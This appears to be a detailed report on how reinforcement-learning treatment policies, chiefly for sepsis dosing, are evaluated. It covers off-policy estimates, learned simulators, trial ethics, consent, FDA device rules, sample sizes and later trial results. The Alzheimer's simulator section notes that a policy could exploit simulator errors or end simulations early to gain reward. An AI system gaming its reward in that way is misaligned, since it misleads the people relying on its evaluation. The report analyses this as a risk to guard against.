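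For the simulated trial, Frost and colleagues spaced decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They trained a controller to act as a competent but imperfect clinician and used it to generate records covering 10 million time steps. They used 18 virtual patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. On each of four versions of the same records, they trained policies with three algorithms, one that imitates the clinician and two designed to outperform it, and repeated the training 50 times for each combination. They then ran the resulting policies on the test patients for up to 48 simulated hours and compared the results with the predictions from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

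| Version of the records | Result when the policies ran | FQE's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Both improving algorithms clearly beat the clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute steps | One algorithm did modestly better than the clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No algorithm beat the clinician | Much too high |
| Four-hour blocks | Every algorithm did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with original timing | Much too high |

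With the two kinds of block, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved. FQE had been the most reliable estimator in Tang and Wiens's sepsis simulator, where the records showed each decision at its true time. Here the researchers fitted it to the same distorted records the policies had been learned from, so it repeated their error. A sponsor who relied on that estimate could have taken a policy worse than current care into a human trial.

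The AI Clinician and most later sepsis policies use four-hour blocks, but this result doesn't show that they are harmful. The simulated decisions came 65 minutes apart on average, so each four-hour block merged nearly four of them. Real sepsis doses may change less often. The simulated intervals were also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The policies trained on four-hour blocks had to make decisions at least every two hours, and might have done better on a fixed four-hour schedule, which the study did not try. A sepsis developer can at least count the reversed pairs in its own records before training a policy.

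### Simulators learned from records

Nobody has equations that connect a litre of fluid to a sepsis patient's survival 90 days later. Survival depends on the infection, the immune response and damage to several organs, much of which doctors can't measure directly. The developer of a sepsis simulator must therefore learn most of it from patient records, which brings back confounding. A simulator trained on the 1,000 patients in the earlier example would predict 82% survival under a policy of never giving the drug, when the true figure is 70%.

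A simulator of Alzheimer's disease shows how hard it is to catch this kind of error. In *ALPACA*, Brady and Yeh (2026) trained a neural network on 12,984 visits by 1,905 participants in a long-running study. Given a patient's history and any combination of 17 classes of medication, the network predicts the patient's condition at the next visit. They tested it on participants who were not in the training data, using the drugs those people actually took, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real courses of disease.

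That is a good test of prediction, but testing a policy also requires the simulator to be right about drugs that patients did not take. Doctors prescribe dementia drugs to people whose memory is already failing, so a network could predict decline very well and still be wrong about what the drugs do. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small.

Brady and Yeh anticipated that a policy might exploit the simulator's mistakes, so they stop the simulation and give a reward of zero for that step if any measurement moves more than three standard deviations from the training average. This rule removes patients with extreme measurements, but not plausible-looking patients whose simulated response to a drug is wrong. A policy could also gain by ending the simulation early, because the reward follows changes in memory, and memory usually declines in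 this disease. The learned policies beat both no treatment and an imitation of the doctors, but Brady and Yeh scored them in the same simulator they were trained in.

The FDA's 2023 guidance would give a reviewer limited help here, because it covers models built on physics or known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven models like this one.

### Whether a better simulator could replace the trial

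Simulations supported the FDA's 2016 decision to let people dose insulin directly from the readings of a commercial glucose sensor, the Dexcom G5, without a confirming finger-prick. Cobelli describes simulations for this purpose that covered 40,000 combinations of physiology and behaviour, including patients who don't notice when their glucose is low. This is the best precedent for replacing some human testing with simulation, but the question was narrow. Developers had already measured the sensor's errors in people, and the simulations showed how those errors would affect doses of a familiar drug.

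A simulator's faults become more dangerous when software uses it to search for the best new dosing policy. The 2008 diabetes simulator understated how often glucose would fall too low, so a policy trained on it could learn to give too much insulin and still look safe when tested in the same simulator. Testing the policy in a second, independently built simulator would help, unless the same gap in knowledge affected both.

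Simulating more patients can't fill such a gap. An evaluator could easily run enough virtual patients to satisfy the rule of three, but the result would limit only the injury rate in the simulator. It would not account for injuries that the equations omit or for nurses who misread the display.

The same problem affects attempts to extend small trials. Cobelli reports a one-day study in which ten people received insulin through the abdominal lining, followed by a four-week simulation with 100 virtual patients that he says confirmed the benefit. The simulated results are reliable only if the model is right, and they can't include a blocked catheter or a change in absorption during the third week unless somebody has put that into the model.

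A good simulator can still help researchers make a trial smaller and safer by eliminating bad policies and choosing sensible starting doses. Schiavon, Visentin and colleagues (2020) used the diabetes simulator to compare two long-acting insulins and guide the design of a clinical trial. Sepsis researchers would first need a simulator that correctly predicts the effects of doses, and the most reliable way to learn those effects is a trial that deliberately varies the doses given to real patients.

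## What clinical trial rules require before and during first use on patients

A trial that varies real doses exposes some patients to a treatment that may be worse than current care. Medical research limits this risk by working in a fixed order. Developers first gather preclinical evidence, which for a drug means laboratory and animal tests. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and patients or their representatives give consent. Researchers then treat a few people, mainly to look for harm. If that goes well, they randomly assign a larger number to the new treatment or current care, while an independent committee watches the results and can recommend stopping.

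For the sepsis policy, old records and simulations replace animal tests, and the later steps apply almost unchanged. The small early study is easy to over-interpret, because even if 20 patients receive the policy's doses and none suffers a dosing injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 14%. The randomised comparison removes confounding because chance, rather than the doctors' unrecorded reasons, decides which patients get the policy.

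### When it is fair to assign treatment by chance

Doctors owe their patients the best treatment they know of, so they need a justification for assigning treatments at random. The usual one is *equipoise*, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) argued that the medical community's uncertainty matters, rather than the individual doctor's.

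Under the older idea, which Freedman calls theoretical equipoise, the evidence for the two treatments must be exactly balanced in the investigator's mind. A hunch can upset this balance, and so can the first pair of results in a trial, since it contributes as much to the final statistics as the last pair. *Clinical equipoise* exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon would once they learned of a new one. An investigator may strongly favour one treatment, as long as they recognise that competent colleagues favour the other. Freedman also requires the trial's design to make it reasonable to expect that the result will settle the dispute.

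A favourable retrospective estimate can end theoretical equipoise without ending clinical equipoise. A developer who believed the AI Clinician's estimate, which implied that deaths would fall from about 17% to below 2%, would have lost theoretical equipoise before enrolling anyone. Clinical equipoise would remain, because the published dispute over the estimate shows that it didn't convince the experts.

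The retrospective estimate may even help create clinical equipoise. Freedman considers it unethical to test a treatment that no experts support, and a new policy may have no expert support until there is credible evidence for it. An estimate with an effective sample size of seven patients shouldn't be enough to earn that support. The quality of retrospective evidence therefore matters even when the sponsor is only asking for permission to run a trial.

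Freedman's argument concerns two treatments for a defined group of patients, whereas a policy makes a separate recommendation for each patient every few hours. Experts could be divided about the policy as a whole and still agree that one of its doses is wrong, such as more fluid for a patient whose lungs are already filling with it. Equipoise about the policy doesn't justify giving that dose. The trial needs a way to block it, either a limit in the software or a doctor who can refuse.

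The second condition rules out trials that are too small to convince anyone or are run under unrealistic conditions. If research staff check every recommendation around the clock, the result may reveal little about how the policy would perform on an ordinary ward at night. Freedman also thinks an investigator with a firm preference may have a duty to disclose it and to explain that other experts disagree.

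### Who decides that the risk is significant

The sepsis policy falls under device rules because it influences urgent treatment. The FDA relaxed its oversight of some decision-support software in January 2026, but it still oversees software that substitutes for clinical judgement or influences time-critical care, according to the law firm Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026).

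The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* defines a significant-risk device as one with a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. It mentions devices of substantial importance in treating disease, which covers software that sets vasopressor doses. The sponsor, the company or person who initiates the study, first judges whether a device meets this definition. Stanford University's *Medical devices* explains that this judgement should consider the device's proposed use in the study, not the device alone.

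A sponsor who thinks the risk is not significant must explain why to the institutional review board. If the board disagrees, the study can't start without FDA approval. The FDA can also require an application. But if the board agrees, the study can proceed under abbreviated requirements without the FDA knowing, as the College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices* points out. The board is then the only outside check, and its members may never have assessed an off-policy estimate.

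The same software could be judged a significant risk in one use but not in another. A board might reasonably find no significant risk in a silent trial, where nobody treating the patient sees the output. If the recommendation is displayed at the bedside of a patient in shock, the sponsor could still argue that the risk is not significant because a doctor makes the final decision, but that argument would be weak if doctors rarely rejected the advice.

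For a significant-risk study, the application must cover the points in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column applies them to sepsis.

| Required content | For the sepsis policy |
|---|---|
| Prior investigations, including unpublished results, whether adverse or supportive | Value estimates, sensitivity analyses and simulations, including the rewards and candidate policies that failed |
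| Protocol, with an analysis showing that the study is scientifically sound | How chance assigns patients, what the comparison group receives, the outcome and the sample size |
| Risk analysis | Fluid overload, excessive vasopressor and software failure, with a way to limit each |
| Device description, including each anticipated change | The exact version, its permitted doses and any planned retraining |
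| Monitoring procedures | Who reviews doses and deaths, and how often |
| Consent materials | A plain statement that software proposes the doses and that experts disagree about the benefit |

The requirement in the first row could expose the undeclared tests that make a published estimate hard to trust. The regulation requires the sponsor to summarize all unpublished information relevant to safety or effectiveness that it holds or could reasonably obtain. On a plain reading, that includes the results of every candidate policy that failed on the same records.

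### Consent when the patient cannot give it

Many patients with septic shock are confused or unconscious. A legally authorised representative, often a close relative, can usually consent for them. When there is no time for that, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sometimes allows a study to proceed without consent. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996), the rule that introduced this exception, calls it narrow. The ethics board must find that all of these conditions hold, and a physician outside the study must agree:

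- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research is necessary to find out what works.
- The patients can't consent, treatment has to begin before a representative could, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.
- Taking part could benefit the patients directly, preclinical studies support this, and the risks are reasonable given the illness and the alternatives.
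- The study would be impracticable without the exception.

The researchers must also consult the communities the patients will come from, publish the plan beforehand and the results afterwards, and set up an independent data monitoring committee. They must keep trying to reach a patient's representative while treatment can still make a difference. The sponsor needs a separate investigational device exemption and the FDA's written authorisation.

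The first condition is plausibly met because septic shock has high mortality. The second is harder to meet because the policy recommends doses for up to three days. The first dose may be too urgent to wait for a relative's consent, but a dose on the second day is not. A trial could avoid this problem by starting the policy only after a representative has consented, though it would then miss the early hours of treatment.

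The third condition depends on the retrospective evidence, which confounding and poor overlap weaken. Patients who can't refuse deserve better evidence than those who can, so a first trial of the sepsis policy should probably enrol only people whose representatives can consent.

A silent trial might qualify for a different waiver. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains that the Common Rule, the general US federal policy on research with people, lets a board waive consent only if the research involves minimal risk. This is a stricter test than "not significant" risk.

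### From past cases to live doses

Developers can take several smaller steps between studying old records and running a full trial. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, proposed one that involves no live patients. They trained a sepsis policy to stay close to clinicians' practice, then showed three intensive-care consultants the histories of ten past patients and asked what doses they would give and how sure they were. They turned each answer into a bell curve over possible doses and counted a proposed dose as acceptable to a consultant if the curve was high enough at that dose.

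| Source of the doses | Fluid: average share of consultants accepting | Fluid: acceptable to none | Vasopressor: average share accepting | Vasopressor: acceptable to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the records | 58% | 13% | 70% | 3% |
| AI Clinician | 62% | 10% | 47% | 23% |
| Li and colleagues' policy | 64% | 3% | 64% | 3% |

This comes close to measuring equipoise for each dose. In almost a quarter of cases, none of the three consultants would have accepted the AI Clinician's vasopressor dose. In 13% of cases, none would have accepted the original doctors' fluid dose either. Li and colleagues suggest that such a result could reflect an event missing from the data, the same gap that causes confounding.

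The study was only a pilot, and its percentages are consistent with a total of about 30 dosing decisions. It also used only records at least 48 hours long, which leaves out patients who died or recovered quickly. A more basic problem is that agreement with the consultants doesn't show that a policy benefits patients, since a policy that copied the consultants perfectly would score excellently and improve nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations must be similar enough to seem safe but different enough to improve care.

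A method called "shadow mode" is a true silent trial only if it runs on current patients. Such a trial can reveal faults that don't show up in a cleaned research database, such as laboratory results that arrive two hours late or a pump that reports in different units. These faults vary between hospitals, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. A silent trial also provides data from new patients whose outcomes no developer has seen, so an evaluator can repeat the off-policy estimate on an untouched test set. *AI as an intervention* recommends both silent trials and off-policy evaluation before an expensive randomised trial. A hospital could also ask doctors to note the reason for each dose during the silent trial.

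A silent trial can't show the effect of the policy's doses. When the policy disagrees with the doctor, the patient gets the doctor's dose, and the next four-hour block starts from the condition that dose produced. Even in silent trials of predictors, it can be hard to establish whether a prediction was right. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

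The way silent trials are run also varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) covered 75 studies, most of which focused on technical measures. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no clear guidelines. A sponsor who says a policy "passed a silent trial" should therefore have to state what the trial measured and what would have counted as failing.

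In *clinician-confirmed use*, the policy recommends a dose to a doctor, who must approve it. Researchers can now observe how long doctors take, which recommendations they override and whether they catch bad ones. Zhao asks researchers to specify in advance when doctors may override the policy and how the analysis will treat those cases. A sound analysis keeps every patient in their randomly assigned group, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. Comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those whose doctors rejected it brings confounding back, because doctors reject advice for reasons that may not be in the record.

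A *restricted action range* is a hard limit in the software, such as no dose more than 20% above or below the doctor's plan. Zhao argues that absolute clinical prohibitions should not be encoded only as large penalties in the reward, because an optimiser can offset a penalty with gains elsewhere. The limit prevents gross errors, and counting how often the software reaches the limit shows how far the unrestricted policy would have departed from normal practice. But the limit also reduces any benefit, and halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it.

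A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each person again at every decision. Researchers developed the design for phone apps that support health. In examples described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), software uses signs such as heart rate and reported stress to decide whether to send a message. Researchers can compare what people do after a message with what they do when none is sent, to learn whether messages work, in which circumstances, and whether the effect wears off.

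In sepsis, a hospital could randomise between two doses at each four-hour block whenever the doctor considered both acceptable. Two hundred patients would provide up to 3,600 randomised decisions, which could show short-term effects on blood pressure, although Komorowski and colleagues warned that short-term improvements can come with worse survival. The hospital would also know the exact probability of each dose, which removes a major weakness of off-policy evaluation. But with 18 decisions each, hardly any patients would follow the same course throughout.

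In a *staged rollout*, hospitals start using the policy at different times, and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Including more patients can reveal rarer harms, along with problems of ordinary use such as untrained night staff. Hospitals should start in random order, because if the company chooses the order, the most enthusiastic and best-equipped hospitals will probably go first, and their results may look better for that reason alone.

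### How many patients a mortality trial needs

Suppose 30% of patients die under current care and the policy would reduce this to 28%. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here

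n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2016) / 0.0004 ≈ 8,100

so the trial needs about 16,200 patients altogether. The answer depends mostly on the size of the effect, because the difference is squared.

| Fall in mortality | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 29% | 32,600 |
| 30% to 28% | 8,100 |
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| 17% to 2%, as the AI Clinician's estimate implied | fewer than 100 |

Two practical problems increase the sample size a trial needs. If doctors ignore half of the advice that would have helped, a two-point benefit shrinks to one point, and the trial needs the sample size in the first row. Doctors may also learn from the software and change how they treat patients in the comparison group, which hides part of the benefit.

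Researchers can prevent this second problem by randomising whole hospitals, but patients in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. This multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 200 patients per hospital and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 3, and each group needs around 24,000 patients.

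### Watching the results and stopping early

Doctors who can see one group doing better may change whom they enrol, so an independent data monitoring committee usually reviews the results in private. Freedman doesn't think keeping the results from doctors is enough to excuse them, because they have a duty to seek out information that affects treatment. The trial may continue because early results are too weak to settle a dispute among experts. It should stop when the committee believes that no open-minded clinician who saw the results would still prefer the losing treatment.

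Statistical stopping rules make the decision to end a trial early less arbitrary. If a committee looked at the data five times and stopped whenever the p-value fell below 0.05, a useless policy would have about a 14% chance of appearing to work. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, a common choice, therefore requires a p-value below 0.00001 at the first of five looks and below about 0.04 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm.

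US device rules also require the sponsor to investigate any unanticipated adverse effect immediately. If the sponsor concludes that the effect presents an unreasonable risk, it must end the affected part of the study within five working days of that conclusion and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect. A significant-risk study can then resume only with approval from both the ethics board and the FDA.

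These deadlines are slow for software. If 200 patients a month entered the policy group and each needed 18 decisions, the policy would recommend about 2,500 doses in three weeks. The protocol should include faster triggers, such as switching the policy off automatically when the data feed fails. The duty also covers only effects that the plan did not anticipate. Doctors expect deaths in septic shock, so no one would notice a few extra deaths caused by the policy until the committee compared the two groups.

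### What researchers must report

Journals and researchers use three standards for describing AI trials, including SPIRIT-AI (2020) for the protocol and CONSORT-AI (2020) for the report of a finished randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) summarises their requirements. A SPIRIT-AI protocol describes the planned system, its place in the workflow, and how staff will handle its inputs and outputs. A CONSORT-AI report explains how people interacted with the system, what skills they needed, and what happened when it made errors.

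DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in live care. Vasey and colleagues (2022) developed its 17 AI-specific and ten general items through a consensus process. They emphasise human factors because whether a decision-support system works depends largely on how the software, its users and their surroundings interact. For the sepsis policy, a DECIDE-AI report would describe the intended patients and users, the safety results, and how doctors responded to the recommendations. The standard doesn't require researchers to measure users' trust, because they have no accepted way to do so, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*.

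None of the three standards sets a pass mark. A trial could meet every item and still be too small, or show that the policy is dangerous. The standards make such problems easier for a regulator to see.

### Whether trials are too slow for software

Developers sometimes argue that software changes too quickly for clinical trials. This objection is reasonable when a trial must detect a small effect on mortality. If 40 hospitals each enrolled ten patients a month, the 16,200-patient trial would take nearly three and a half years, plus 90 days to learn whether the last patients survived. A company that updated its policy every six months would have updated it seven times by then.

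But little of this delay comes from the regulator. A study with ethics approval can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Most of the delay comes from enrolling enough patients to detect a small benefit, whereas a large one could be detected much sooner. The same 40 hospitals could test the AI Clinician's implied gain with less than a month of enrolment. A developer who advertises a very large retrospective gain therefore can't reasonably claim that testing it would take too long.

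A software update doesn't always make an old trial worthless, because patients' bodies still respond to fluid in the same way. A trial that supports one dosing pattern is still informative about later versions that dose similarly. Makers also have little experience of trials on which to base the complaint. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials.

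*Adaptive designs*, which change a trial according to rules fixed in advance, partly solve this problem. One design stops the trial early, which saves time when the effect is large but much less when it is small. Another assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. This works well for phone messages, where the response comes within hours, but the sepsis trial would enrol about 1,200 patients before anyone knew whether the first had survived 90 days.

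A trial can also let new versions replace old ones and compare each version with patients who receive current care during the same period. With an update every six months, each version would have only about 1,200 patients per group. That is barely enough to detect a five-percentage-point fall in mortality, and far too few to detect a two-point fall.

US rules let a sponsor make a developmental change during a study and notify the FDA within five working days, provided that the change responds to information from the study, has credible support, and doesn't significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. Correcting a unit conversion would probably qualify. Retraining is harder to classify, because it can leave the design untouched and still change the dose for thousands of patients. A careful sponsor would list planned retraining in the original application. The DECIDE-AI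 experts were divided about changing a system during its evaluation, since this can make the results hard to interpret.

A more promising approach is to test the updating procedure itself. The protocol would specify when the policy is retrained, on which data, and what checks each new version must pass. The trial would compare patients treated under this changing policy with patients receiving current care, which would measure the average effect of all the versions used. A harmful version used for one month of a 40-month trial would hardly change that average, so each update would still need its own safety check before it was used on patients.

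## How retrospective claims fared in later trials

If estimates from old records usually agreed with later trials, a regulator could trust them more and ask for smaller trials. Researchers have made this comparison many times for individual drugs, but rarely for learned policies.

### Copying drug trials with insurance records

In a *target trial emulation*, analysts use existing records to copy a randomised trial as closely as they can. They apply the trial's entry rules, find people who started each of the two treatments, adjust for differences between the groups, and count the same outcome over the same period. Then they compare their result with the trial's.

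The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the team chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and could plausibly be reproduced with insurance claims data, which recorded the treatments, entry criteria and main outcome. The team used three US claims databases, ran each emulation in more than one database where possible, and pooled the results.

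Shirley Wang and colleagues published the comparison in 2023. Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the trials' effects and the emulations' effects was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could emulate closely with claims data and 0.53 for the other 16. The team made this exploratory split after the main analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall correlation.

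A broader review by Canlong Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found less agreement. Across 106 pairs of emulations and trials, the correlation between their results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 in the 62 pairs with closer emulation. The review also tested whether chance could explain the gap between the two results in each pair. Of the 106 pairs, 22 failed this test, compared with the five or so that would fail by chance alone. Among the 62 closer pairs, eight failed, compared with about three by chance.

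On average, the emulations' effect ratios were only 3% lower than the trials', a difference that chance could explain. But they were 24% lower in the nine pairs that measured blood clots in veins and 20% higher in the five that measured respiratory outcomes. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the average, which doesn't help a regulator deciding about one drug. The true agreement may also be lower than these figures suggest, because only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had publicly registered a protocol. An analyst who already knows a trial's result can keep adjusting the emulation until it matches, even unintentionally.

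### From one drug to a sequence of doses

Two differences suggest that agreement would be worse for a learned policy such as one for sepsis dosing. A drug emulation compares two treatments that patients in the records took, whereas a learned policy may recommend a course of doses that none of them received. Most of the emulated trials also compared two similar active drugs, and doctors have little reason to give one of these rather than the other to sicker patients. But they set vasopressor doses according to how sick the patient is, and adjust them every few hours.

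The treatments in an emulation come from the trial, so the analyst can't choose them for their good results in the records. Developers of a policy usually pick the candidate with the highest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too high because of the winner's curse. A policy's effect also depends partly on whether doctors follow its advice, whereas an emulation compares treatments that patients took.

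Canlong Wang and colleagues report that three design features explained much of the disagreement between claims studies and trials in RCT-DUPLICATE. One was starting treatment in hospital, which mattered because insurance claims don't show it. Sepsis studies that use intensive-care databases avoid this problem, because those databases record hospital drugs. But only two of the review's 106 pairs came from intensive care, so there is almost no direct evidence about how well such records predict trial results.

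### Insulin for hospital patients

The clearest tests of learned dosing policies come from type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Guangyu Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system built from the records of 12,981 patients in two Shanghai hospitals. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will change. The other learns to choose doses by trying them on this predictor, and is also trained to stay near the doses that doctors gave.

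The retrospective case for RL-DITR included a favourable weighted importance sampling estimate and a plot showing better glucose control in patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. The plot has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's. A separate comparison measured how closely RL-DITR's insulin doses agreed with those an expert panel chose for 40 past patients, but not how the doses would affect glucose. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

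The developers then treated 16 patients for five days, with doctors approving each dose. Average glucose fell and nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, though with so few patients the true rate of such episodes could be as high as 17%. The study had no comparison group, and the developers called for a large randomised trial.

An overlapping research group has since completed such a trial of a different system, iNCDSS, which does not use reinforcement learning. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained it on the records of 3,275 patients using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees to make a prediction. They first tried it in a small study without a comparison group. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) then randomly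 assigned patients in three hospitals to iNCDSS or to dosing by senior specialists.

| Study | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR, 5 days | 16 | The same patients on the first day | Glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| iNCDSS, about 7 days | 23 | The same patients on the first day | Glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L |
| iNCDSS, 5 days | 149 | Senior specialists, by random assignment | Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time, against 73.6% |

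The third row suggests that most of the large improvement in the first two would have happened anyway. The patients were in hospital because their glucose was too high, and it usually comes down once staff provide regular meals and adjust insulin daily. Senior specialists without the software kept glucose in range for nearly as much of the time.

The randomised trial had a *non-inferiority* design, meaning it tested whether the software was worse than the specialists by more than a set margin. The margin was six percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the software's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so iNCDSS passed. The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that the software was better than the specialists.

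Retrospective evidence suggested that iNCDSS performed about as well as senior doctors, and it did so in the trial. But the claim was modest, and the trial lasted five days and excluded people with severe infections or serious heart, liver or kidney disease. Doctors accepted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they would catch a bad one.

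Trials like this are less common than a search for "AI insulin trials" would suggest. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews iNCDSS alongside automated pumps and adaptive dose calculators, and warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different software. Many of these systems did not learn their dosing from past patients' records.

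### Phone calls to mothers

A learned policy that allocates phone calls has been through more rounds of testing than any of the dosing policies above. The Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Its staff can phone only a few each week to encourage them to listen. The policy estimates how likely each woman is to start or stop listening with and without a call, then chooses the women for whom a call should make the most difference. Its developers first trained it on data from a 2020 study, believing that past behaviour could identify those women.

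The first field test supported this. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that after seven weeks, the group in which the policy chose whom to call had 32.0% fewer drops in listening than a group that got no calls. Calling the same number of mothers in order of registration reduced drops by only about 5%, so most of the benefit came from choosing which mothers to call.

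*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes two follow-up studies, each with the policy retrained on data from the study before it. The prediction error in the table is the average error in the estimated probabilities.

| Study | Mothers | Calls per group each week | Prediction error | Reduction in drops, compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 23,000 | 125 | 0.382 | About 30% |
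| January 2022 | 44,000 | 250 | 0.451 | Not significant |
| May 2022 | 15,000 | 175 | 0.345 | Not significant |

The May 2022 version made the most accurate predictions but did not repeat the first result. Verma and colleagues explain that overall accuracy is a poor guide because the policy acts only on the top of its ranking. Overall accuracy counts errors about mothers near the bottom, which have no effect, as well as errors about those near the top, which can waste a call.

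The developers also tried *decision-focused learning*, which trains the predictions according to how good the resulting decisions would be. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes a later randomised trial in which this version reduced drops by 31% compared with no calls, while the older training method reduced them by 10%. Only the new method reproduced the large benefit found in the 2021 study. The older method achieved about a third of its original result, so a sponsor who relied on the 2021 study alone would have greatly overestimated its effect.

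All these studies measured whether mothers kept listening to the messages. A mother counted as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Zhao notes that improving such short-term behaviour may or may not improve long-term health.

### Choosing an antidepressant

PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool that ranks antidepressants for each patient. Its prediction models use individual results from randomised trials as well as health records, according to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. The tool also asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid.

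The PETRUSHKA trial randomly assigned 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK to usual care or to a tool that personalises antidepressant treatment. After eight weeks, 17% of the tool group had stopped treatment, compared with 27% of the usual-care group, according to ReachMD's *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD* (2026). Symptom scores were also better in the tool group at 24 weeks, but a lot of data were missing and the trial was not double-blind.

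Even if the benefit is real, it is hard to say how much of it came from the predictions. Patients may be more willing to continue with a drug they helped to choose. Separating the two effects would require a third group of patients who discussed their preferences with a doctor without seeing the ranking.

### Sepsis policies remain untested

No published trial has tested whether a learned sepsis policy reduces deaths. The most advanced registered study of the AI Clinician is a bedside study in four intensive-care units. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists it as observational, with 64 planned participants and an unknown status, and the entry has not changed since February 2023. A study of that size could not detect a realistic effect on mortality.

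The most prominent recent claim comes from OVISS, a 2025 study that used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure. The software learned from more than 3,500 patients and was tested on the records of nearly 11,000 others. Lesnick reports that it would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the software's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

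Confounding could explain this difference, as it could for the AI Clinician. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah accepts the case for earlier vasopressin but says the study doesn't show that the software decides better than clinicians. As of December 2025, HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* described the software's use in real clinical settings as still planned.

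A trial could test this claim. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 implies mortality of about 26%, and detecting that difference would take roughly 1,800 patients per group. A related trial, VASSPR, compares a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin, with groups of patients switching between the two, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*. Its result could support or undermine the case for earlier treatment, but it would not test the software's choices for individual patients.

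### Bail decisions in New York

Outside medicine, the best-known retrospective claim concerns judges' decisions to release or jail defendants before trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained software on New York City cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. In their simulations, releasing defendants according to these predictions could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

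The obstacle was *selective labels*, meaning the records contain outcomes only for the people judges chose to release. If a judge jailed someone, nobody can know whether that person would have come back to court. Looking at similar defendants who were released may not help, because the judge may have noticed something the records omit. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* gives the defendant's demeanour as an example.

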